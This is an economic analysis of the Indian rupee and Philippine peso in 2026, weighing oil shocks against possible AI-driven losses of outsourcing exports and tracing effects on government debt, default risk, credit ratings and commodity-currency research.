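The rupee began 2025 near 86 per dollar and ended the year near 90. In its November 2025 projections, the IMF assumed an average of 87.7 for the fiscal year that began in April 2026, according to Business Standard. The rupee has been weaker than that since the fiscal year began.

Money was leaving India before oil became expensive. According to a research report that Infinity Compliance reposted, between July–September and October–December 2025 India's current account deficit narrowed slightly, to $13.2 billion, while its balance of payments deficit grew from $10.9 billion to $24.4 billion, mainly because of capital outflows. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $65 a barrel then and rose to $82–84 after war broke out in the Middle East.

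In May 2026 the rupee fell to a record low of 96.96, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Rupee Comeback* (2026). The Reserve Bank kept its main interest rate at 5.25 percent in June and tried to attract capital instead, as IMPRI's *Financing India's External Balance* describes. Its June swap facility brought in $122.8 billion of deposits by the end of September, but these did not end the pressure on the rupee. The bank raised interest rates on 7 October, and the rupee still closed at 96.78. The bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, maintained that the currency was undervalued in real terms, according to Kochuveedan's *Rupee ends at 5-month low of 96.78 despite RBI rate hike* (2026).

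Three days later the central bank went further and offered to supply dollars directly to the state-owned oil companies, which are among the country's biggest dollar buyers (Deccan Chronicle, *RBI Steps In to Support Rupee as It Nears Record Low*, 2026). It also restricted speculative bets against the currency. By 16 October the rupee was at 94.92 after its best week in seven months, and Kochuveedan (2026) credited the central bank's measures in *RBI curbs help rupee post best week in seven months*.

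Reserves fell sharply during these efforts. Xinhua's *India's forex reserves fall by nearly 2.7 bln USD* (2026) reports a drop of about $68.65 billion in two months, to $717.1 billion on 30 October. That is more than half of what the swap facility had raised. The weekly data do not separate dollar sales from changes in the value of gold and other currencies, so the central bank may have sold less than $68.65 billion.

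Foreign investors then returned, putting a net $17.8 billion into Indian shares and bonds in November, and the rupee strengthened from 94.90 to 92.30 during the month, according to *Rupee Defence Must Preserve the Market's Ability to Manage Currency Risk* (Matwani, 2026). Net inflows from April to November were only $7.8 billion, so investors must have withdrawn a net $10 billion or so in the previous seven months. The rupee briefly touched 91.55 on 1 December, and on 4 December the Reserve Bank raised its main rate by half a point, to 6 percent.

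India's reserves kept falling in November while the rupee rose. They stood at $699.4 billion on 27 November (Xinhua, *India's forex reserves fall below 700 bln USD-mark*, 2026), down $17.7 billion from four weeks earlier. An $11.4 billion drop in the value of India's gold over the same period accounts for most of the decline. A falling reserve total is therefore weak evidence that a central bank is defending its currency.

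### The peso

The Philippine peso ended 2025 at about 59 per dollar and had fallen to 61.84, then a record low, by 24 July 2026. Manila Bulletin's *Peso hits all-time low of ₱61.84 per US dollar* (2026) linked that low to a rebound in oil prices. By 19 October the peso had set 28 record lows that year, according to Xinhua's *Philippine peso logs record low* (2026). It closed at 64.17 on 27 October.

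The Philippine central bank took a more relaxed approach than India's. On 22 October it raised its main interest rate by half a point to 5.50 percent, but Governor Eli Remolona said the reason was inflation, according to Xinhua's *Philippine pesos fall further* (2026). The next day, Daily Tribune's *Philippine peso record low USD exchange rate* reported his statement that the bank was not raising rates to defend the peso. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported him as saying that the central bank would intervene once the peso had fallen far enough to affect inflation.

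The central bank was nevertheless selling some dollars. Magsaysay (2026), in *Philippine reserves fall to four-year low of $97.4 billion*, attributes the fall in reserves in October to these sales and to government withdrawals for foreign debt payments. The bank later revised the October figure to $98.0 billion, which was $12.8 billion less than at the end of 2025. Reserves still covered 6.1 months of imports and 3.2 times the country's short-term foreign debt. The balance of payments deficit for January–October was $10.6 billion, up from $4.6 billion a year earlier. The central bank mainly blamed the goods trade deficit and outflows of portfolio investment.

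| | Rupee | Peso |
|---|---|---|
| Per dollar, end of 2025 | about 90 | about 59 |
| Record low in 2026 | 96.96, in May | 64.17, on 27 October |
| Late November 2026 | 92.30 | 63.68 |
| Loss of value since end of 2025, at the low | 7% | 8% |
| Loss of value since end of 2025, late November | 2.5% | 7% |

The peso has fallen by less in real terms. S&P expects Philippine prices to rise by an average of 6 percent in 2026. If prices abroad rise by 3 percent, a 7 percent nominal fall is a real fall of 4 to 5 percent.

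### Oil or AI?

Oil alone could explain much of this. In April–June 2026, India's petroleum imports cost $11.4 billion more than a year earlier. Losing a fifth of its business process outsourcing exports would cost India about that much over a whole year. Goldman Sachs estimates that when oil prices rise 10 percent, India's net import volumes fall about 6 percent, according to Asianet Newsable, so the bill rises by only 3 or 4 percent. Even so, the IMF expected India's current account deficit to grow from 0.9 percent of GDP in 2025–26 to 2 percent in 2026–27, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's CAD To Widen to 2 per Cent in FY27*.

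That increase of 1.1 points is almost the size of the AI loss in the example country. With India's response of 0.12, the depreciation formula gives a fall of about 9 percent, and the rupee lost 7 percent at its low. The figures are close partly by luck, because investors were also moving the rupee, and it regained most of the loss within weeks. Still, the comparison shows that AI would have to destroy a large part of India's exposed exports to put as much pressure on the rupee as one oil shock. But a country can reasonably borrow to get through an oil shock, because prices may fall again, while it can't reasonably borrow to cover a permanent loss of clients.

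People who follow the peso seldom cite AI as a reason for its fall. Michael Ricafort, chief economist of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation, blamed the global oil crisis in Xinhua's *Philippine peso depreciates to new record low* (2026). John Paolo Rivera, of the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, cited a strong dollar, oil prices, geopolitical uncertainty and demand for foreign currency. Cigaral (2026), in *Peso breaches 64:$1 level*, pointed to worries about growth and inflation. S&P cut its forecast for Philippine growth in 2026 from 2.9 to 2.4 percent because of weak public spending, according to 菲律宾商报's *標普下調菲經濟增長預期 支出疲軟成主因* (2026). Outsourcing revenue was still growing, so there was little lost income to attribute to AI.

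India's case is less clear. Service exports supported the rupee, and the IMF (2025) credited them with helping to contain the current account deficit. The India Forum's *India's External Sector Woes* (2026) traces the pressure on the rupee to weaknesses older than the war, including low private investment and a growing goods deficit. Free Press Journal's *India Could Benefit If Global AI Boom Falters* reports that in October V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, attributed the pressure to strained relations with the United States, expensive oil, higher interest rates abroad and India's small role in the AI investment boom.

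Nageswaran's explanation involves AI but not lost exports. Global funds wanted shares in companies that profit from building AI, and India's stock market has few of them, so the money went elsewhere. He expects some of it to return if the boom fades. If he is right, a crash in AI shares would help the rupee. If investors instead left because they expect AI to replace Indian programmers, the rupee would benefit from evidence that AI was advancing more slowly.

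The few relevant observations slightly favour Nageswaran's account. In July 2026 investors left crowded bets on AI hardware, the Nifty IT index rose 16.7 percent, and foreigners bought a net $1.6 billion of Indian shares. Zhu attributes the rebound largely to the move out of AI hardware and does not take it as proof that Indian software has recovered. The IMF is more worried about a crash, and warned in October that a correction in AI-driven stock markets could hit India (Business Today, *IMF warns AI market correction could hit India*, 2026). Nageswaran and the IMF could both be right, because investors may sell everything at first in a crash and look for neglected markets later.

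Cheaper oil offers a rough way to separate the causes. When crude prices eased in November, the rupee recovered, with help from foreign investors and the central bank's curbs. But the peso barely moved, and was at 63.675 to the dollar on 25 November, according to the Philippine Star's *1$:63.675* (2026). Weak growth is the most likely reason. If the peso stays this low after growth recovers, with oil still cheap, lost outsourcing income would become a more plausible explanation, and the loss should by then show up in Philippine service export figures.

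## How a weaker external position raises government borrowing costs

When a country loses service exports, its economy slows, its government collects less tax, and its currency may fall. Lenders may also ask for higher interest. Each of these changes raises government debt relative to GDP, a ratio lenders watch closely. How fast the ratio rises depends on how much the government already owes, in which currency, and how soon it has to replace old loans with new ones.

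### The debt equation

For moderate changes, economists approximate the yearly change in the ratio of debt to GDP like this:

change in debt ratio ≈ debt ratio × (interest rate − growth rate + foreign-currency share × depreciation) + primary deficit

The interest rate is the average rate on all existing debt, and the growth rate is the growth of GDP in local currency, including inflation. Depreciation here is the percentage rise in the local-currency price of foreign currency. The primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest payments, minus revenue.

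Suppose the example country has government debt of 60 percent of GDP and pays 6 percent interest on it on average. Its GDP grows by 8 percent a year, and its primary deficit is 1.2 percent of GDP. Growth exceeds the interest rate by 2 points, which lowers the debt-to-GDP ratio by 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 points a year. The primary deficit adds the same amount back, so the ratio stays at 60 percent even though the government borrows every year.

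If 30 percent of the debt is in foreign currency and the local currency falls by the 6 percent needed to close the external gap, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises by 60 × 0.30 × 0.06 = 1.1 points. The government owes about $5.4 billion more without any new borrowing, nearly as much as the country's yearly net foreign-exchange loss of $6.0 billion. This increase happens once, and it reverses if the currency recovers. If the depreciation also raises domestic prices, GDP in local currency rises too, which offsets part of the increase.

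Slower growth and higher interest rates add less to the debt ratio in any one year, but their effects last longer. The loss of exports shrank the example economy by 2.5 percent, before any help from a weaker currency. If that happens over five years, it lowers growth by half a point a year and adds 0.3 points a year to the debt ratio. Interest rates half a point higher add another 0.3 points a year once the government has refinanced its old bonds, for a total of 0.6. If it refinances a seventh of its debt each year, higher rates add less than 0.05 points in the first year.

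Interest could rise because lenders fear a weaker currency or a default, or because the central bank raises its own rate.

### Lost taxes

Governments generally collect revenue from service exports indirectly, by taxing the wages and profits the exports generate and what workers spend in shops, so the revenue lost when exports fall depends on who loses income.

A Filipino call-centre agent who earns ₱360,000 a year, about $6,000, pays roughly ₱16,500 in income tax, less than 5 percent, because the first ₱250,000 is exempt. Many Philippine outsourcing companies pay no income tax for their first years and then pay 5 percent of gross income in place of most other taxes. In India, the rates that took effect in April 2025 exempt most salaries up to ₹1.2 million, so a junior programmer on ₹400,000 pays no income tax. A manager on ₹2 million pays about ₹190,000, or nearly 10 percent. The Indian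 government would therefore lose little income tax if AI replaced junior programmers, but much more if it replaced their managers. It would also lose revenue if contractors had to cut their prices, because Indian companies pay about 25 percent tax on their profits.

Figures for the total tax from outsourcing are scarce, but the average tax burden gives a rough upper estimate. Philippine government revenue was 16.7 percent of GDP in 2024, according to Manila Bulletin's *'A' credit rating dream at risk* (2026). If the example government loses 16.7 percent of the $12.5 billion fall in GDP, its revenue drops by $2.1 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of GDP. The actual revenue loss may be smaller because of the exemptions, but the government may also spend more on people who have lost their jobs.

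The table adds these effects together for a debt of 60 percent of GDP, on the assumption that the tax loss builds up evenly over the first five years.

| Points added to the debt ratio | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency 6 percent weaker | +1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth half a point lower for five years | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Interest half a point higher on refinanced debt | less than +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
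| Lost tax revenue | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| **Total** | **+1.5** | **+0.9** | **+0.7** |

The debt ratio rises from 60 percent to about 64 percent after five years and 67 percent after ten. The depreciation attracts the most attention in the first year, but lost taxes add more to the ratio over the decade. To hold the ratio at 60 percent, the government would eventually have to raise taxes or cut spending by 0.7 percent of GDP, about $3.5 billion a year, which would slow the economy further.

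### Borrowing after a temporary or a permanent loss

Borrowing lets a country spread a temporary loss of foreign currency over many years. If the example country lost $6.0 billion in one bad year, it could borrow that amount at 6.5 percent and pay $0.39 billion in interest every year from then on. It could easily afford the interest once its exports recovered, and it would never have to cut its imports by the full $6 billion.

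If the $6.0 billion loss is permanent, borrowing only postpones the cut and adds interest. A government that knew this would do better to adjust early and borrow only to spread the adjustment over a few years.

Governments seldom know in time whether a loss of export income is temporary. An oil importer can look up the futures price of oil for delivery in two years, but call-centre work has no futures market. A finance minister whose country has lost a tenth of its outsourcing contracts cannot tell whether clients are postponing orders or have replaced the work with software. Ministers also have a political reason to assume the loss is temporary, because doing so lets them avoid spending cuts.

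### Why governments default

A company that stops paying its debts can lose its assets in court, but creditors can seize very little from a government. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz (1981), in *Debt with Potential Repudiation*, explained why governments repay anyway. In their model, lenders refuse to lend again to a government that has defaulted, so it can no longer borrow in bad years. The government compares the two options each year and defaults when

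value of defaulting (income) > value of repaying (income, debt)

The value of repaying or defaulting is the living standard it allows now plus the living standards it leads to later, with later years counting for less. Defaulting saves this year's debt payment but means giving up future loans. More debt lowers the value of repaying but leaves the value of defaulting unchanged, because a government in default pays nothing, however much it owes. Above some level of debt the government will always default, so nobody will lend it that much.

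Lenders set the interest rate by comparing the repayment they expect from the government with what a safe bond would pay. Suppose a safe bond pays 4 percent, the chance that the government defaults next year is 3 percent, and lenders would recover nothing in a default. To match the safe bond on average, the government must promise them 1.04 ÷ 0.97 = 1.072 dollars for each dollar lent. The interest rate is therefore 7.2 percent, and the sovereign spread is 3.2 percentage points. If lenders expect to recover half their money in a default, the spread is about half as large.

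Lower income leaves a government worse off whether it repays or defaults, so it isn't obvious that governments should default in bad times. Cristina Arellano (2008), in *Default Risk and Income Fluctuations in Emerging Economies*, showed why they do. The government most needs money in a poor year, but lenders then offer new loans only at high rates or not at all, so repaying means sending more abroad than it borrows. Arellano also assumed that default does proportionally more damage to the economy in good years. When she fitted the model to Argentina, which defaulted in 2001, the model's interest rates rose in recessions and its government typically defaulted when output was about 8 percent below trend.

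The example economy loses 2.5 percent of GDP, less than a third of that. But income shocks in Arellano's model fade by about half after three years, and a country whose clients have switched to AI cannot expect the same recovery.

*Defaultable Debt, Interest Rates and the Current Account* (Mark Aguiar and Gita Gopinath, 2006) compares temporary and permanent income shocks. In one version of the model, income always returns to a steady trend after a shock. In the other, shocks change the trend itself, so a bad quarter lowers income permanently. The government defaults about twice in 10,000 quarters in the first version and about 23 times in the second.

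A government in a temporary recession wants to borrow until income recovers, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with lenders. After a permanent loss of income, it has no recovery to borrow against and future loans are worth less to it, but it still owes what it borrowed when it expected to be richer.

Even the higher figure is only one default a century, far fewer than many emerging economies have had, so comparing the two figures is more useful than either figure alone. In these models the government repays its debt in goods, much as if it owed dollars, and has no central bank that can create the money it owes. The models therefore describe the dollar debts of the Philippines or a small exporter better than India's rupee debt.

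### Debt in the government's own currency

India's government owes only about 5 percent of its debt in foreign currency, while the Philippine government owes nearly a third. Closing an external gap of 1.2 percent of GDP would take a depreciation of about 10 percent in India and 9 percent in the Philippines, according to the estimates in the previous section. That would raise the debt ratio by 0.4 points in India and 1.7 points in the Philippines.

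The Philippine figure overstates the danger to the public sector as a whole. The government's foreign-currency debt is roughly $92 billion, and the central bank holds $98 billion in reserves, which gain value in pesos when the peso falls. But those gains belong to the central bank, which cannot simply hand them to the treasury, and the reserves shrink if it sells dollars to support the peso.

When a government borrows in its own currency, foreign lenders bear the loss if that currency falls, but they can pull their money out. Agustín Carstens and Hyun Song Shin of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, called this problem "original sin redux" in 2019.

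Suppose an American fund buys a one-year rupee bond that yields 6.5 percent, and the rupee then loses 7 percent. The fund gets back 1.065 × 0.93 = 0.99 dollars for each dollar it invested, so it loses 1 percent even though the bond paid in full. If the fund sells its other rupee bonds to avoid further losses, their prices fall, which raises the interest rate the government must offer on new ones. The sales also weaken the rupee, which hurts the remaining foreign holders. A government's borrowing costs can therefore rise even if it has no dollar debt.

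This risk is small in India because foreigners hold only about 3 percent of the central government's bonds. Indian banks, insurers and the Reserve Bank hold most of the rest. Banks must keep 18 percent of their deposits in safe assets, mainly government bonds, so the government has buyers even when foreigners leave. Moody's named this domestic financing as a credit strength, according to Ada Derana's *Moody's affirms India's Baa3 rating, maintains stable outlook* (2025). But banks that buy more government bonds have less to lend to businesses, and domestic savers also want higher yields if inflation rises.

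Rating agencies give little weight to the currency of a government's debt. Moody's rates both India's rupee debt and its foreign-currency debt Baa3, and Fitch also makes no distinction between the two in its grade for India. Moody's rates the Philippines' local- and foreign-currency debt Baa2, according to GMA News' *Moody's affirms PH 'Baa2' rating, stable outlook*.

### India and the Philippines compared

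India owes much more than the Philippines, so it is more exposed to slower growth and higher interest rates, but it is better protected against a fall in its currency. The table's figures for currency, maturity and foreign holders are approximate, date from around 2025 and cover central government debt. The last two rows apply the debt equation to each country's total debt.

| | India | Philippines |
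|---|---|---|
| General government debt | 84.4% of GDP, 2025–26 | about 58% of GDP at its expected peak, 2026–27 |
| Interest payments | 23.7% of revenue | more than 14% of revenue (forecast) |
| Interest payments, median for similar ratings | 8.4% (Fitch) | about 9% (Moody's) |
| Foreign-currency share of debt | about 5% | about 32% |
| Average maturity | about 13 years | about 7 years |
| Foreign holders of local-currency bonds | about 3% | about 5% |
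| Sovereign spread on dollar bonds | none, as the government has not sold dollar bonds abroad | about 1 percentage point or less in 2025 |
| Points added by a depreciation that closes a gap of 1.2% of GDP | 0.4, once | 1.7, once |
| Points added by half a point less growth | 0.4 a year | 0.3 a year |

The Indian debt and interest figures are Fitch's, as reported in BasisPoint Insight's *Fitch Affirms India's BBB- Rating; Pegs 2026-27 GDP Growth at 6.4%* (2026). The Philippine figures come from *Moody's affirms Philippines' Baa2 rating* (2026). General government debt includes both central and local government debt.

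The Indian government's debt has long maturities, so higher interest rates raise its costs slowly. If it refinances about a thirteenth of its debt each year, a half-point rise in interest rates adds about 0.03 percentage points to its debt-to-GDP ratio in the first year. The Philippine government refinances its debt about twice as fast. Since the Indian government has no dollar bonds, investors have to estimate its dollar borrowing costs from the bonds of state-owned Indian companies and banks.

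India's debt ratio is also more sensitive to growth forecasts. Fitch expects the ratio to fall to about 79 percent by 2030–31 if GDP in rupees grows by 10.5 percent a year, according to Reuters' *Fitch affirms India rating on robust growth* (2026). That is a decline of 5.4 points in five years. Mishra, the Axis Bank economist, attributed 0.8 points of India's growth in 2025–26 to IT and business services. If that contribution disappeared and nothing replaced it, the ratio would be about 3.4 points higher after five years, offsetting more than half of the expected decline.

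The milder forecasts would barely change the debt ratio. Capital Economics estimated that AI might slow the growth of India's service exports by up to 0.4 percentage points a year. Because these exports are about a tenth of GDP, this would directly lower GDP growth by around 0.04 points and add 0.03 points a year to the debt ratio.

Forecasts of Philippine debt have recently missed by more than the example country's debt rises over five years. In August 2024 Moody's expected general government debt to settle at about 50 percent of GDP, according to the Philippine Department of Finance's *Moody's affirmation of PH credit rating reflects strong confidence*. Two years later Moody's expected debt to peak at about 58 percent. If both figures use the same definition, the forecast rose by 8 percentage points although outsourcing income had not visibly fallen. An AI shock could therefore be hard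 to notice in the debt figures for several years.

### Ratings in 2026

Moody's ratings of Baa1, Baa2 and Baa3 correspond to BBB+, BBB and BBB− at S&P and Fitch, so Baa3 is Moody's lowest investment-grade rating. An outlook indicates which way an agency is likely to move a rating over the next year or two.

| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB, stable (affirmed 27 August) | BBB+, stable (outlook cut from positive, 8 April) |
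| Moody's | Baa3, stable (affirmed in September) | Baa2, stable (affirmed 24 August) |
| Fitch | BBB−, stable (affirmed 11 August) | BBB, negative (outlook cut from stable, 20 April) |

The two outlook cuts show that agencies respond to a weaker external position. S&P cited the risks that the war in the Middle East posed to the Philippine balance of payments and public finances, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Fitch cuts Philippines' rating outlook as growth prospects dim* (2026). Fitch mainly cited disrupted public investment and the energy shock, according to Manila Bulletin's *Fitch warns of potential Philippine credit rating downgrade* (2026). A corruption investigation into flood-control projects had stalled government construction in late 2025. Fitch also expected the current account deficit to widen from 3.3 to 3.8 percent of GDP, and warned that years of deficits would make the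 Philippines a net external debtor in 2026, owing foreigners more than it holds abroad. India is still a net external creditor, according to a Fitch comparison of Asian countries reported by Fibre2Fashion.

A loss of outsourcing exports would widen the same deficit. In the example country the loss was 1.2 percent of GDP, more than twice the increase in the deficit that Fitch forecast for the Philippines in 2026. The loss was also permanent, whereas Fitch did not assume the energy shock would last. Fitch also saw problems other than the energy shock.

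Moody's was less worried in August, when it regarded the Philippine slowdown as mostly cyclical and expected growth of 3.6 percent in 2026 and 5.3 percent in 2027, with government debt then stabilizing. It also said the government could borrow easily at home and abroad and had enough reserves to withstand swings in global capital flows, according to 菲律宾商报's *穆迪確認菲律賓Baa2投資級評級 展望穩定* (2026). S&P has since cut its 2026 growth forecast to 2.4 percent, so the recovery Moody's expected would now start from a lower point.

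In June Benjamin Diokno, a member of the Philippine central bank's policy board, said that the country risked losing its investment grade (Inosante, 2026, *'Philippines faces risk of losing investment-grade ratings'*). That would take two downgrades by Fitch or Moody's and three by S&P, which is unlikely within a year. An economist quoted in The Manila Times' *'Upgrade story clearly over', says economist* (2026) made the more plausible claim that Fitch's decision ended the government's hopes of an A rating. The Japanese agency Rating and Investment Information already rates the country A−, with a stable outlook (Guay, 2026, *Palace cites investor confidence as Philippines retains investment-grade ratings*).

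India is closer to losing its investment-grade rating, since a single downgrade by Fitch or Moody's would be enough. But all three agencies have stable outlooks on it. They see its public finances as its weakness and its external position as a strength, which service exports help to maintain. In September Moody's raised its forecast for India's growth from 6 to 7 percent, partly because services remained strong, according to Business Today's *Moody's raises India GDP growth forecast to 7% from 6%* (2026). In August Fitch expected the Reserve Bank to raise its main rate only to 5.5 percent in 2026 and India's reserves to reach $733 billion by March 2027, but the rate is already 6 percent and reserves are below $700 billion.

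A lower rating would also raise costs for private borrowers. Banks often base their loan rates on the interest rate on government debt, according to Manila Bulletin, so a downgrade can make borrowing more expensive even for a shopkeeper in Cebu with no connection to outsourcing.

### What the agencies say about AI

Press accounts of the 2026 rating reviews of India and the Philippines don't mention AI or outsourcing as a reason for any rating or outlook, or as a trigger for a downgrade. Moody's listed "resilient remittances and service exports" among the supports for Philippine growth, and in its 2024 review it expected outsourcing revenue to grow gradually. A fall in that revenue would therefore remove something Moody's has counted in the Philippines' favour.

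Moody's came closest to identifying the risk in its *Global Emerging Markets* outlook for 2027, published in November 2026. Daily Pioneer's *AI can bring productivity gains with job risks* (2026) reports that Moody's warned AI could raise productivity while displacing jobs in emerging economies with large IT and outsourcing industries, though the effect on India was not yet clearly visible. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Can Boost Productivity With Impact on Jobs* (2026) adds that Moody's thinks a lack of computing capacity, digital infrastructure and skills could increasingly limit what most emerging economies gain from AI. Moody's has not linked this warning to a change in either country's rating.

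Fitch has concentrated on other risks from AI. In July 2026 it named a fall in AI-driven stock markets as one of two immediate threats to credit worldwide, BusinessToday's *Fitch Global Risk Outlook* (2026) reported. It also warned that AI could threaten jobs and tax revenues, particularly in developed economies, according to The Tribune's *AI driving credit risk, may threaten jobs and tax revenues*. Rich countries collect more tax from office workers' wages than India or the Philippines, but they don't depend on those workers for foreign currency. In its August review of India, Fitch noted that protests over leaked medical exams might reflect young people's worries about jobs, which it did not blame on AI, and could push up public spending.

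The agencies have been more specific about companies. In March 2026 Fitch judged that software, media and services companies faced growing competition from cheap AI substitutes, which could reduce their prices and profits, according to Ada Derana's *AI-Related Risks Rising for Software, Media, and Services Corporates* (2026). S&P expected the damage to software companies' credit to be gradual and to vary by company, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Won't Trigger Wave of Downgrades in Software Sector, S&P Says* (2026). If the damage to Indian contractors is also gradual, the Indian government would have years to adjust before the losses became large.

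Moody's affirmed Malaysia's A3 rating in June 2026 partly because of its exports of AI-related goods, according to Xinhua's *Moody's affirms Malaysia at A3 stable on AI-related growth* (2026). Those exports were already visible in the trade figures, while losses of Indian or Philippine service exports are still a forecast. Bond investors can act on forecasts, so India's and the Philippines' spreads will probably rise before the agencies change either country's rating.

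Rating agencies may not mention AI when they downgrade a country. According to *S&P affirms India's 'BBB' rating with stable outlook* (Gaurav, 2026), S&P could lower India's rating if growth slowed materially "on a structural basis," and Fitch has a similar condition. Both agencies distinguish a lasting slowdown from a temporary one, as Aguiar and Gopinath did, and a permanent loss of service exports could meet either condition. In the Philippines, Fitch could cite weak growth or a widening current account deficit, even if lost call-centre contracts had contributed to both.

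## What commodity price collapses did to currencies and sovereign debt

No country has yet lost a large service export to AI, so evidence on how such a loss would affect a currency and a government's debt has to come from other exports. Commodities provide the most evidence. The prices of oil, copper, coffee and sugar have collapsed many times, and economists have measured what followed in dozens of countries, usually treating a collapse as a shock to the terms of trade.

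### Output

Economists disagree about how much these shocks affect output. In *The Terms of Trade, the Real Exchange Rate, and Economic Fluctuations*, Mendoza (1995) attributed nearly half of the fluctuations in GDP to them. He modeled an economy that produces exports, import substitutes, and services that are not traded abroad, such as haircuts. He estimated the usual size of changes in the terms of trade, ran the model with shocks of that size, and compared the resulting swings in output with the actual ones.

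Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2015), in *How Important Are Terms Of Trade Shocks?*, put the share at only about 10 percent. They used annual data from 1980 to 2011 for 38 poor and emerging countries, including India and the Philippines. For each country they estimated a set of linked equations, called a structural vector autoregression, that show how the real exchange rate, the trade balance, GDP, investment and consumption respond to the terms of trade. The terms of trade depend only on their own past:

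terms of trade this year = a × terms of trade last year + shock

In the median country, a 10 percent fall in the terms of trade lowers GDP by 0.36 percent, the trade balance by half a percent of GDP and the real exchange rate by 1.6 percent. About half of a terms-of-trade shock disappears within a year. These shocks explain 13 percent of the variance of output in both India and the Philippines, but in 24 of the 38 countries the effect on output was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimates measure the terms of trade as deviations from a trend and assume that a small country cannot move world prices, so any surprise in its terms of trade must come from abroad.

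Much of the disagreement comes from whether economists measure output at base-year prices or by the imports it can buy. Suppose a country mines 100 tonnes of copper a year, exports all of it and imports everything its people consume. The price of copper then falls by 30 percent relative to import prices, and the mines cut production to 95 tonnes. Real GDP, measured at base-year prices, falls by 5 percent. But the copper now buys only 0.70 × 95 = 66.5 percent of the imports it used to buy, so the country's purchasing power falls by 33.5 percent.

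Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe ran a version of Mendoza's model and found that terms-of-trade shocks explained 27 percent of the variance of output in the median country when output was measured by purchasing power, and 9 percent when it was measured as GDP at constant prices. They reject the larger figure because it divides swings in purchasing power by swings in constant-price GDP, so it is not a true share. The criticism is fair, but a government that owes dollars repays them out of purchasing power, and constant-price GDP leaves out most of the purchasing power it loses when export prices fall. The model also failed to identify which countries were most sensitive to these shocks, since the correlation between its predictions and the estimates from the data was −0.1 across the 38 countries.

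Di Pace, Juvenal and Petrella (2022), in *Terms-of-Trade Shocks are Not all Alike*, argue that the ratio of export to import prices hides part of how price changes affect an economy. A developing country's export and import prices tend to rise together when the world economy booms, so much of the movement cancels out in the ratio, although each price affects the economy differently. The correlation between the two prices was 0.82 in the median country of their sample and 0.94 in India.

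One study built separate export and import price indices for 38 developing countries from world prices of commodities and manufactures. To separate price shocks from changes in world demand, it used 23 events that had little to do with the state of the world economy. In 1986, for example, a drought in Brazil raised coffee prices, which was a favourable export shock for Guatemala. A typical rise in export prices raised GDP by 0.3 percent, and a typical fall in import prices raised it by 0.18 percent. Together, the two kinds of shock explained about 8 percent of the variance of output in the first year and 31 percent over ten years, with export prices accounting for the larger part.

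When Di Pace and colleagues combined their new indices into a single ratio, it again explained only about 10 percent, so better data alone did not produce the higher figure. The central finding of the study's final version, published in 2025, is still that a rise in export prices and a fall in import prices have different effects.

In the median country in this sample, export prices vary about twice as much as import prices, but in India import prices vary more, and in the Philippines the two vary about equally. Neither country has much experience of a collapse in its export prices. The price indices cover only goods, so they leave out the outsourcing industries.

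Both recent studies first subtract a smooth trend from each series. If a country lost an export for good, part of the loss would look like a change in the trend and drop out of the results. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe found much the same share, 9 percent, when they used year-to-year changes instead, so removing the trend probably did not hide large effects. But the shocks in their data faded quickly, and permanent losses were too rare for any method to measure their effect.

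### Currencies that follow commodity prices

Economists usually struggle to explain exchange rates with economic data, but Chen and Rogoff (2002), in *Commodity Currencies and Empirical Exchange Rate Puzzles*, found an exception in Australia and New Zealand. Both countries float their currencies and earned more than half of their export income from commodities. Their real exchange rates followed the world prices of the commodities each country exported, with an elasticity of about 0.75, so a 10 percent fall in those prices went with a real depreciation of about 7.5 percent. The Australian estimates, from 70 quarters between 1984 and 2001, ranged from 0.39 to 0.81 depending on the method. In Canada, where commodities made up little more than a quarter of exports, the link mostly vanished once Chen and Rogoff removed the trend.

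*Commodity Currencies* (Cashin, Céspedes and Sahay, 2003) tested whether real exchange rates moved with commodity export prices over the long run in 58 commodity-exporting countries, 53 of them developing. It used a monthly price index of each country's non-fuel commodity exports from January 1980 to March 2002. The index and the real exchange rate moved together in only 22 countries, half of them in sub-Saharan Africa. In those 22, commodity prices accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in the real exchange rate on average. *Commodity Currencies and the Real Exchange Rate*, a later paper by Cashin and Céspedes, put the share of countries with a link at about one-third.

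The Australian elasticity implies a response more than four times as large as the 1.6 percent that Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe found. Their sample includes countries that fix their exchange rates and countries that export mainly manufactures. Official terms-of-trade data also contain more errors than wool or copper prices, which traders can look up. The Australian figure is probably better for a floating currency whose exporters depend on a few products, and the smaller one is probably better for a typical developing country.

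### Fixed and floating exchange rates

When export prices fall, a floating currency loses value and makes the country's goods cheaper to foreigners almost at once. Under a fixed exchange rate, those goods become cheaper only as wages and prices fall, which employers and workers resist. Broda's *Terms of trade and exchange rate regimes in developing countries* compared the two systems in 75 developing countries between 1973 and 1996. The real exchange rate fell immediately in countries that floated, but in countries with a peg it fell only slightly, and after about two years. A 10 percent fall in the terms of trade lowered output by 1.7 percent more in the average country with a peg than in the average country with a float. Broda and Tille's *Coping with Terms-of-Trade Shocks in Developing Countries* concludes that a flexible exchange rate makes the contraction much milder. However, the shock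 raises prices under a float and lowers them under a peg.

Governments choose their exchange rate systems, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the system itself. A government may peg its currency because its banks owe dollars or because people distrust its central bank, and either weakness would make a fall in export prices more damaging under any system. The advantage of floating also shrinks when a country has a lot of foreign-currency debt.

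### Spreads and waves of default

Lenders appear to charge countries more when their export income is unstable, even in good years. In *Determinants of sovereign risk*, Hilscher and Nosbusch (2010) studied the spreads of 31 emerging countries from 1994 to 2007. They found that countries whose terms of trade were one standard deviation more volatile paid about 1.6 percentage points more, roughly half of a standard deviation in spreads. A badly run country might have both volatile trade prices and a poor credit record, so they repeated the test using an index of world prices for each country's commodities, which its government could not influence. The result held, and also held after they controlled for global conditions and credit ratings.

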